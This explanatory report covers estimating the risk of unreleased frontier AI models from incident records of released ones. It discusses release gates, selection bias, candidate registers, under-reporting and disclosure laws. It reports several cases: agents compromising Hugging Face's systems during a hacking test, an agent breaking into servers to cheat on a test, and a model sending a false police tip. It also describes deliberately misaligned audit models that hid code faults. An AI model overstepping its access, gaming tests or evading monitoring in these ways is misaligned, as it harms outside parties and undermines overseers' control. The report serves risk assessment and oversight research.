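# Estimating the risk of unreleased AI models from the record of released ones

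## How release gates limit what is known about AI risk

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, test each new model before release and hold some back. Reports of misuse, accidents and other harm in everyday use therefore come only from models that a developer had already judged acceptable. Many important decisions concern other models, such as those that failed their tests, those that only the company's own staff use, and those that nobody has built yet. Estimating the risk of these models from the record of released ones means reasoning from a filtered sample. Courts, lenders, drug regulators and epidemiologists have faced versions of this problem for decades, and nearly all the statistical methods for handling it come from their fields, but few people have applied these methods to AI.

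### What a release gate is

A release gate is the set of tests and decisions a model must pass before its developer offers it to outside users. Any model version assessed at the gate is a candidate. A candidate that passes and goes into outside use is a released model. A withheld model is a candidate that the developer shelves, restricts to a few partners or keeps for internal work instead of offering it for general outside use.

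Companies publish the rules of their gates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent evaluator of AI models, counts twelve such policies. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Nine contain conditions for halting a planned deployment. (The two nines overlap in eight companies: Magic has thresholds but no halting conditions for deployment, and Naver the reverse.)

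OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the sequence. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open an unprecedented new route. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for more, such as attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

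A model over a threshold also gets a second document, the Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes or narrower conditions of use. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

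Other gates work differently. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to a set of capability levels. A model that reaches none of them counts as acceptable. Google can release a model that reaches a misuse level to outside users only after a governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. It can exempt low-risk deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, from the full capability assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves more to judgement. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that weighs the risks of its models against their benefits, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment.

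A company's release gates also change over time. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has presented its most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. An incident record that spans several years therefore includes models released under different rules.

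OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through such a gate publicly. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased, and that it was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed that its largest planned training run of this kind was on hold and that it would revise the framework. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It also reported, in *Path to Astra*, that the model now refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

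OpenAI released Astra two days after that (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). A limited set of organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, while access to its strongest hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The public therefore received Astra after several weeks of extra work on its safeguards. Incidents from September onwards reflect both the model and that work, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would have behaved without it.

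### Why the field record is filtered

Field data are observations of a model's behaviour and harms in real use after release. Analysts calculate a rate of harm by dividing the number of harms by the exposure, which is the amount of use measured in conversations, agent hours or users. A withheld model has not been in general use outside its developer, so it has no comparable rate.

Developers test models before release to find the dangerous ones. If the tests work at all, the released models are safer on average than the withheld ones, and the better the tests are, the less reliable the released models are as a guide to the risk of the withheld ones. Withholding models at random would do little damage to such estimates.

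Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If a defendant goes home and commits another offence or misses the court date, the court records it. A detained defendant cannot reoffend in the community, so the court has no such outcome to record, and its absence is not evidence that the defendant would have behaved well. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Medicine has a similar, older problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, an estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy based on those patients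 alone can be badly wrong for everyone else.

Selection bias is the error that results from applying an estimate based on observed cases to cases that differ from them systematically. Its severity depends on which data are missing. With censoring, only the outcome is missing. The court still has each detained defendant's file, with age, charge and past convictions, and knows how many such files there are. With truncation, the whole case is missing, so a researcher who receives only the files of released defendants cannot tell how many people the judge detained or who they were.

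The same release gate can produce both censoring and truncation, depending on who is looking. The developer faces censoring, because it has each withheld model's test results and design and lacks only the outcome in outside use. An outside researcher usually faces truncation, because withheld models can be missing from the public record entirely. OpenAI commits to publishing test results for major deployments. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model, but internally deployed ones only if they could pose certain risks well beyond those in an earlier report. Neither commitment extends to a candidate that the company shelves without using it. A regulator that could demand a list of all candidates could turn its truncation problem into a censoring problem, which would be a gain even if the list came with no new outcomes.

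Courts can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but not all of those defendants are in jail because a judge considered them dangerous. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge may set bail, which the defendant then pays or fails to pay. Some people stay in jail because they are poor. A developer may also drop a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as its running cost, and models withheld for such reasons need not be riskier than released ones.

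The bail comparison is imperfect because a withheld model, unlike a detained defendant, can still harm outsiders. OpenAI describes an incident in which AI agents, while taking a test of hacking skill, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. No customer was using the agents. Such incidents are evidence about risk, but a record that counts only harms from released products will miss them.

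### Which questions a filtered record can answer

A record that covers only approved cases can be used to test a stricter approval rule but not a more lenient one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates this with a lending company he once advised. The company wanted to know whether software could make better loan decisions than its officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. AI developers can likewise check whether a new safety test would have caught the released models that later caused trouble, but they cannot use field data to check whether the models they stopped would have been harmless.

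Analysts usually correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the observed cases that resemble the missing ones. A pollster who has reached too few young people counts each young respondent more heavily, which works only if some young people answered. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often cannot deal with selective labels, even when the analyst can see everything the decision-maker saw. Consistent decisions are a large part of the difficulty. If judges always detain defendants of a certain kind, there are no released defendants of that kind to give more weight to. A capability threshold is meant to be similarly consistent. If a developer never releases a model above some level of ability without a given safeguard, there will be no field data on such a model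 to reweight.

The filtered record can also influence later release decisions. Google may consider the historical incidence and severity of related events when it judges the remaining risk. Data that suggest little attempted misuse of models at a given level can justify weaker safeguards for the next model. This is sensible if the past models resemble the next one. But there may have been few incidents because earlier gates were strict, in which case relaxing the gate would remove the protection that kept incidents low. OpenAI notes in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that some new risks may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never occurred.

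### An invented year of 20 candidates

As an invented example, suppose that a developer reviews 20 candidate models at its release gate in one year, releases 14 and withholds 6. Within a fixed period of standard use, 2 of the 14 cause a serious incident. "Standard use" means that every model gets the same exposure, so that a popular model does not look dangerous merely because more people used it.

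The rate among released models is 2/14, or 14.3%. The rate for all 20 would be the share that cause a serious incident if the developer released every one of them on the same terms. Nobody knows that number, because six outcomes are missing. Write *w* for the unknown rate among the six withheld models. Then

rate for all 20 = (14/20) × (2/14) + (6/20) × *w* = 0.10 + 0.30 × *w*.

The field data provide the 0.10 but not *w*. The 0.30, the share of candidates the developer withheld, comes from the developer's own files, and an outside researcher facing truncation doesn't have that number either.

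Using 14.3% as the rate for all 20 models gives an error of 0.30 × (0.143 − *w*), which is the share withheld times the difference in risk between the released and withheld models. The error is zero if the gate stops no models, or if the withheld models are exactly as risky as the released ones. If three of the six withheld models would have caused a serious incident, the true rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and the released rate is 10.7 percentage points too low. If the developer had instead dropped six harmless models to save money, 14.3% would be too high.

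D'Amour's lopsidedness applies here too, because a developer can use its release record to evaluate a stricter gate but not a looser one. Suppose the developer runs a new test on stored copies of the 14 released models and finds that it would have stopped four, one of which caused an incident. The stricter gate would have released 10 models, with one incident among them, a rate of 10%. All of those outcomes are on record. (This assumes that the ten would have behaved the same without the other four on the market. If users of those four had switched to the ten, the ten would have had more exposure and perhaps more incidents.) If a looser gate would have released two of the six unreleased models, the developer has no outcomes to count for those two.

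### Why more field data does not fill the gap

The 14.3% figure is subject to two separate errors. One is sampling error, the chance variation in a limited number of cases. The same developer with the same gate might see one incident or four in another such year. With only 14 models, this error is very large. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 14, treating the models as independent, runs from about 2% to 43%. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of models.

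The other is selection bias, and its formula above has no term for the number of cases. In the table, only the number of candidates increases. The invented gate still releases 70% of candidates, and 14.3% of released models and half of withheld models are dangerous.

| Candidates | Released | Standard error of the released rate | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 9.4 points | −10.7 points |
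| 200 | 140 | 3.0 points | −10.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 0.9 points | −10.7 points |

With 2,000 candidates, the confidence interval runs from 12.5% to 16.1%, well below the true rate of 25% for all candidates. The additional data has narrowed the interval and made the analyst more confident in an estimate that is too low.

A developer gets more field data mostly by watching the same models for longer. Another hundred million conversations would show more precisely how often each of the 14 released models misbehaves, which would help with decisions about those models. But the sample would still contain only 14 models, so the extra data would do little to reduce the sampling error in the share of models that cause incidents. There would also still be no field data on the six unreleased models.

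The small number of models seriously limits every method borrowed from other fields. Econometricians built their tools for selection bias to handle thousands of cases, such as defendants, borrowers or workers in a survey, but there are only dozens of frontier models. The huge number of conversations with these models does not make up for this, because a gate passes or stops a whole model. The sample for studying selection is therefore only as large as the number of decisions developers have made.

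Those few decisions are also not independent of one another. OpenAI describes Astra's safeguards as building on those of GPT-5.6, and successive models from one company can share training methods and therefore faults. Fourteen releases from one developer may thus provide less information than fourteen unrelated defendants would. An analyst who wants to know how the decision to withhold depended on test scores, intended use and the strength of the safeguards would have to separate these three influences using only the six refusals in the invented year.

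## Choosing the target and building the record

The unknown rate *w* in the invented year was the share of the six withheld models that would cause a serious incident if the developer released them on the same terms as the other 14. The developer might instead add protections before release, as OpenAI did with Astra, or give a model only to its own staff. An analyst has to specify which model the estimate covers, which safeguards it will have and who will use it, because the answers can change the risk several times over.

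### Four different targets

Let *Y*(*m*, *s*, *e*) be the number of serious incidents over a fixed amount of exposure if a developer deploys model *m* with safeguards *s* in setting *e*. The setting covers who uses the model, what tools and permissions they give it, and who monitors it. Chance affects *Y*, so the target is its expected value, E[*Y*], the average over many imagined repetitions. People who argue about unreleased models often have one target in mind while quoting evidence about another.

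| Target | Expected outcome | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| A withheld model, released as it stands | E[*Y*(*m*, *s*₀, outside)] | Whether the gate was right to stop it |
| The same model, released with safeguards | E[*Y*(*m*, *s*₁, outside)] | Whether to release it now |
| A model used only inside the company | E[*Y*(*m*, *s*₂, inside)] | Whether staff should go on using it |
| A model not yet built | E[*Y*(*M*, *s*₃, outside)] | How strict future rules should be |

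Here *s*₀ is the set of protections the candidate had when the gate stopped it, *s*₁ is the improved set the developer proposes, *s*₂ is the set that applies to staff, and *s*₃ is a guess about future practice. The capital *M* stands for a model that nobody can test yet. Its expected value is an average over the models the company might build, so it depends on a forecast of what they will be like.

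Suppose a model would cause 8 serious incidents per million agent hours if released as it stands, 1 if released with the new safeguards, and 3 when used by the company's engineers, who work with some of the safeguards off. A regulator would be wrong to cite the 8 to block the version with the new safeguards, and a developer would be wrong to cite the 1 to reassure people about internal use.

The analyst also has to choose between estimating incidents per hour of use and total incidents. Suppose outside users would run the improved model for 100 million hours a year, with 100 incidents, and engineers would run it for 2 million hours, with 6 incidents. Internal use would have three times as many incidents per hour, but outside use would account for most of the total.

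The term "serious incident" needs the same care. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template: how many events of a given kind happen in a given period among a given group exposed in a given way? For a hacking risk, the question might be how many times per year the model breaks into other people's systems among outside customers who let it control a computer. Writing the question this way makes it harder to switch targets without noticing.

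The Hugging Face incident shows why the unit of analysis is the model together with its safeguards and setting. Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, and that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking. The incident is direct evidence about internal testing with the safeguards off, but much weaker evidence about what the same model would do in customers' hands with the safeguards on. Narayan also notes that companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. A released model's clean public record likewise does not cover what the model does when engineers run it without its filters.

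### Testing before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model before and after adding safeguards (also called mitigations), such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report both results. The earlier tests show what the model is able to do, and so how much harm could follow if somebody got round the safeguards, or obtained the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran the model without safeguards. The later tests show how well the safeguards stand up to someone determined to misuse the model.

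Neither result can replace the other. Suppose the weaker of two released models can give useful answers to 4% of dangerous requests and complies with 50% of them, while the stronger can usefully answer 80% and complies with 2.5%. If each model complies equally often whether or not it can answer usefully, both give useful help on 2% of dangerous requests, and their field data look alike. Without safeguards, the figures would be 4% and 80%. Field data come from released models with their safeguards in place, so they bear most directly on release with safeguards. To assess the stronger model without safeguards, an analyst needs results from tests run before the safeguards were added.

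FAR.AI tried the idea on four models since replaced by newer ones. Its researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to set off the models' filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same, between 70% and 75%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1, but scored only 55% and 45% on the knowledge questions, so a failure of their safeguards would have mattered less. FAR.AI calls this a proof of concept, and its cut-offs for acceptable knowledge and compliance were arbitrary. Even so, the results for o1 and GPT-4o show that two models with nearly the same knowledge can differ more than threefold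 in how often they help.

OpenAI's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report together provide both kinds of evidence, but only for models that cross a threshold. Refusal tests also cover only harms that start with a person's request. A model that refuses to help a hacker may still break into a website on its own while trying to finish a task, so a refusal rate such as Astra's 91.5% is little evidence of how likely that is.

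### A register of every candidate

The developer's files already contain much of what an analyst needs to know about withheld models, but they usually lack a single register with a row for each candidate, whether or not it passes.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Permanent identifier, date of entry to the gate, the model it descends from |
| Gate scores | Every test result, before and after safeguards, and the version of the rules then in force |
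| Decision and reason | Released, restricted, internal only or shelved; whether for safety, cost or something else |
| Revisions | Each later version on its own row, with a link to the earlier one |
| Exposure | Conversations or agent hours, inside and outside the company, under each set of safeguards |
| Incidents | What happened and when, when staff noticed, when they told anyone, which safeguards were on, and whether anyone came to harm |
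| Monitoring coverage | The share of use that the developer checks for incidents, and how often the check misses one |

Staff should start the row when the candidate enters the gate. If they fill it in only after a decision, the register will omit models dropped during testing, including any dropped because their early scores were alarming. The developer also needs a rule for what counts as a candidate. Training produces many intermediate versions, and a company could keep bad ones out of the register by discarding them just before the formal tests. Logging every version that takes even one of the gate's tests would make this harder, though not impossible.

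Each revision needs its own row because a developer often changes a model that fails a release gate rather than abandoning it. OpenAI was withholding Astra on 7 August 2026, but released it with stronger safeguards less than a month later. If OpenAI overwrote the August entry with the September one, its register would show a release and no refusal. Two linked rows let an analyst see which version was withheld and what changed before the release.

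The register needs to include the reason for each refusal, because a model the developer drops over its running costs is not evidence of what the gate blocks as dangerous. In practice the reasons will often be mixed, and a company may prefer to call a safety problem a commercial decision.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, shows one way to handle such disputed entries. Several of its practices are worth copying. Every record has a permanent identifier and a quotation from its source, and the compilers mark a field as missing when the source doesn't give the information, so that readers don't mistake a blank for a no. They also flagged 113 records in which the agent's own part in the event was debatable. Of the records they coded as an agent acting, 33% involved real harm to somebody. Reclassifying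 the debatable records to make this figure as low and then as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. A developer could do the same with its disputed refusals, calculating each result once as if they were all about safety and once as if none were.

For an outside researcher, the main benefit of a register is that it turns truncation into censoring. In the invented year, the register adds six rows to the 14 for released models, and the column for outcomes in general use is blank in those six. The researcher still does not know *w*, but now knows that its weight in the formula is 0.30, and can use that weight to calculate bounds on the rate for all 20 candidates.

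The six rows also contain test scores, so the researcher can check whether any released model scored about as badly as the withheld ones. If some did, their field data are relevant to the withheld models. If none did, anyone who estimates *w* from the field data is extrapolating and should say so. Suppose the register also shows that the developer dropped two of the six because of their running costs and gave a third to its engineers. The two dropped for cost might well resemble the released models. The third has a record of internal exposure and incidents, which is of some use even though it is evidence about a different target. A regulator could also ask to test the remaining three directly, for example through deployment simulation, in which the developer runs an unreleased model on recorded real conversations. People outside the company can do none of this for a model they don't know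 exists.

### Under-reporting as a second filter

The gate keeps some models out of the record. Under-reporting then removes some of the incidents that the released models cause. The number of incidents in any collection is roughly

reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of incidents reported.

If the number of reported incidents involving a model doubles, the model may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may have become interested. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point about public databases of AI incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and they found a rare opportunity to measure how much this ambiguity matters.

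California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and to declare their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared those records with the self-driving-car entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on the news media. Working from each source separately, they assigned every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two sources always agree, was

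(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

(The paper gives the comparison period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates span only 74.)

Part of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state received at least one collision report every month, so the two sources could not have matched in more than half the period. They also collect different things, since a bumper scrape that a company must report to the state is unlikely to make the news. But the monthly counts, which don't depend on the six phases, were barely related either, with a correlation of 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a statistically significant match. Experts who read the individual reports did better and could identify the main changes in which companies had cars on the road. The result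 is still discouraging for an analyst who only wants to count entries. Nobody can repeat the check on AI models, because no government collects the equivalent of mileage for them.

The mileage figures also made it possible to check whether the rate of incidents had changed. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant.

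Counting entries can also mislead because one entry may represent one event or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 included six individual cases, three safety tests by researchers and three broader accounts, including an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that these 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations in total. They treat recorded harm as a hard minimum because the true total cannot be lower than what is already on record, but that minimum depends on whether the analyst counts safety tests and company estimates.

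The share of harmful events in a record also depends on how the events came to light. In the Agent Incident Registry, 202 records are attacks seen in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved real harm. In another 285 records, researchers reported or demonstrated a weakness, and only 5 of those involved real harm. The overall share of harmful events, 38%, therefore mostly reflects how many researchers were looking for weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues explicitly warn against using it as a failure rate.

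### Bounding a rate when some incidents go unreported

An analyst who does not know what share of incidents gets reported can still work with a range. Suppose that another invented developer's models run for 40 million agent hours in a year, and that 12 serious incidents come to light. If *r* is the share that comes to light, the estimated rate per million hours is

12 / (40 × *r*).

If every incident is on record, *r* is 1 and the rate is 0.3. If only 20% are, there were about 60 incidents and the rate is 1.5. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5, and more data of the same kind would not narrow this fivefold range. Chance widens it further. A standard 95% interval for a count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21, and combining the two sources of uncertainty gives a range of about 0.16 to 2.6.

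Now suppose 24 incidents come to light the next year over the same number of hours. If *r* has not changed, *r* cancels out of the comparison and the true rate has doubled. This is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to levels. But if *r* rose from 20% to 100%, the true number of incidents fell from 60 to 24, and if *r* fell from 100% to 20%, the true number rose from 12 to 120.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A jump in reports during the second half of 2026 therefore comes partly from people searching old logs.

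The same arithmetic applies to the year of 20 candidates. If between 20% and 100% of the released models that caused a serious incident are known to have done so, then between 2 and 10 of the 14 did, and the formula becomes

rate for all 20 = (between 0.10 and 0.50) + 0.30 × *w*.

In this example, the unknown reporting share moves the answer by up to 40 percentage points, while the six missing outcomes can move it by at most 30. An analyst who concentrated on the gate and took the incident reports at face value would be ignoring the larger source of uncertainty.

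A reporting share of 20% is plausible. An incident reaches the public only if the developer notices it and then discloses it. A company that notices half of its incidents and discloses 40% of those will report 20% of the total. Developers can estimate the share they notice by having staff closely read a random sample of logs and check how many of the incidents they find had already set off the routine monitoring. If the monitoring caught 4 out of 10, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 74%. Serious incidents will rarely turn up in a random sample, so the company would have to rely on milder ones, or plant fake incidents and see whether the monitoring catches them.

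Outsiders have fewer options. Kumar and colleagues, who merged 115 duplicates while building their registry, warn against using the overlap between public sources to estimate how many events went undisclosed. Their sources were not independent random samples, so the duplicates can't support such an estimate.

Applying one value of *r* to every developer is also risky. A company that monitors all its agents closely will record more incidents than a careless one whose agents behave identically, so a table of raw counts would make the careful company look worse. Monitoring may also differ between internal and outside use of the same model, which is another reason to record coverage separately for each.

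Late discovery distorts the most recent figures most, so recent months nearly always look safer than they were. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip about a homicide that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Anyone who had counted that summer's incidents at the end of August would have missed it. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an event and its report.

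### What the disclosure rules produce

Mandatory reporting could raise the share of incidents on record. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 allow 72 hours and take effect at the start of 2027. The three laws use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no case so far of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met that definition.

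New York's definition of an incident, which appears in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, covers cases such as loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's servers to cheat on a test may fit neither description, so a year of reports under such a law could contain no incidents even if several break-ins occurred.

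The reports that do arrive will contain little information. According to IRMI, a New York report must include the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These items don't include the exposure, which an analyst needs to calculate a rate, or the safeguards in force at the time.

California exempts the reports from its public-records rules and publishes only a yearly summary with the names removed, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The California Legislature encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their less advanced general-purpose models.

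The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the act does not require anyone to publish those reports or combine them with the separate ones on high-risk AI systems. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, and the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta note that it is unclear whether the act obliged OpenAI to report the incident. The act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The European Commission says in non-binding guidance that the definition also covers cybersecurity breaches.

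The White House has made a broader demand than the state laws do, with less legal backing. In October 2026 Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The model had been looking for a practice form that failed to load. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the demand applies to every AI company and that the statement left unclear how the government would enforce it and what the penalties would be. The demand is broader than the state laws because it covers any incident involving a company's models, including unreleased ones.

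Federal agencies followed within days with voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that it introduces the "control incident", in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant steps that compromise its operator's controls. This counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The guidance also sets up channels for sharing near misses. If companies took part, the government would learn about misbehaviour by candidates that never reach the public, but not how many candidates there were or how long each one ran without trouble.

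However, a frank report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November officials from the White House task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure. If agencies adopt the idea and it works, a larger share of incidents will be recorded, and analysts will have to avoid mistaking that for a rise in danger.

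None of these reporting duties requires a developer to list the candidates it has stopped. California and New York come closest, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, confirms that both laws apply to models a company uses only internally. A summary may therefore include a withheld model that engineers use every day, but it will not include one that went straight into storage after failing its tests, because there is no internal use to assess.

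Illinois goes further by requiring yearly audits by an independent third party, starting in 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Auditors who examine how a company manages risk will presumably come across its refusals. But the company has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, and state officials receive the report on request, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A regulator who wanted a register of candidates would have to ask for one separately.

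The most detailed outside view of internal models currently comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about the models' abilities and how staff used and monitored them. The assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

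METR's accompanying list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR's own tests produced 18 of them, 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. These counts can't be turned into an incident rate, because METR picked its 18 as the most interesting from a larger number and there is no total for how much the agents were used. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or to notice. Any company could leave the exercise without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so the published report would name the same four companies even if a fifth had joined and then left.

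## Working out what the gate selects on

A register would show an analyst which candidates a developer stopped. To estimate how risky those candidates are, the analyst must also know how closely the gate's test scores follow real risk. This matters because released models resemble withheld ones less when the gate is more accurate.

### How accuracy sets the gap

For simplicity, call a candidate dangerous if it would cause a serious incident within a fixed period of standard use, and safe otherwise. Suppose that 30% of a developer's candidates are dangerous, and that the gate stops 90% of those while wrongly stopping 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 30 dangerous models and 665 safe ones pass. The dangerous share of the models that pass is

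30 / (30 + 665) = 4.3%.

The gate stops the other 305, and 270 of them, or 88.5%, are dangerous. The table puts this gate between the two extremes.

| Gate | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Dangerous share of released models | Dangerous share of withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to risk | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30% | 30% |
| The example | 90% | 5% | 4.3% | 88.5% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

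The first gate could be a lottery, or a cost-cutting rule that happens to stop as many models as the gate in the example. Its field record needs no correction. The perfect gate produces a field record with no serious incidents.

An analyst never sees the whole table. Field data can supply the 4.3%, if every incident comes to light, and a register can supply the number of models withheld, but those two figures fit many different gates. If the gate stops a share *d* of the dangerous candidates, the 30 that got through are the remaining 1 − *d*, so the number of dangerous models it stopped is

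30 × *d* / (1 − *d*).

With *d* at 90%, that is 270 of the 305 withheld models. At 80% it is 120, or 39%, and at 50% it is 30, or 10%. An error of ten percentage points in the gate's estimated accuracy can therefore change the estimate for the withheld models by a factor of more than two.

A developer can measure *d* by planting models it knows to be bad and counting how many its tests catch. Anthropic has deliberately made models misaligned, meaning that they act against their developer's intentions, and then audited them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives the results. In earlier exercises the audits caught a single altered model, then 7 out of a group of 10, all of a group of 4 and all of a group of 3. They missed the most recent one, which put faults into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file.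 (The company's monitoring of everyday use did pick up that behaviour.)

Counting every altered model equally gives 15 out of 19, or 79%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 94%. In the example, the dangerous share of the withheld models ranges from 12% to 100% for values of *d* in that interval. Even this is optimistic, because the exercises used different methods and mostly weaker models, and nobody knows whether a planted fault is easier to find than one that arises by accident.

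### Taking the test again

A developer whose model fails can test it again. Suppose the developer gets up to five attempts with an unchanged model and the results are independent, so a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each time. It fails all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it has a 41% chance of passing at least once. A safe model almost always passes at least once. The gate now releases 123 dangerous models and 700 safe ones, and the dangerous share rises from 4.3% to about 15%.

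| Attempt on which the model passes | Dangerous models | Safe models | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 665 | 4% |
| Second | 27 | 33 | 45% |
| Third | 24 | 2 | 94% |
| Fourth or fifth | 42 | 0 | over 99% |

Safe models seldom fail once and almost never fail twice, so nearly all models that pass on a late attempt are dangerous. If all we know is that a model passed, it has a 15% chance of being dangerous, but that estimate is far too low for a model that needed three attempts.

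Retesting lets more risky models through, which is worse for the public, but it also makes the field record a better guide to the developer's candidates. With a single test, the rate among released models is 25.7 percentage points below the 30% rate for all candidates. With five attempts, it is 15.1 points below.

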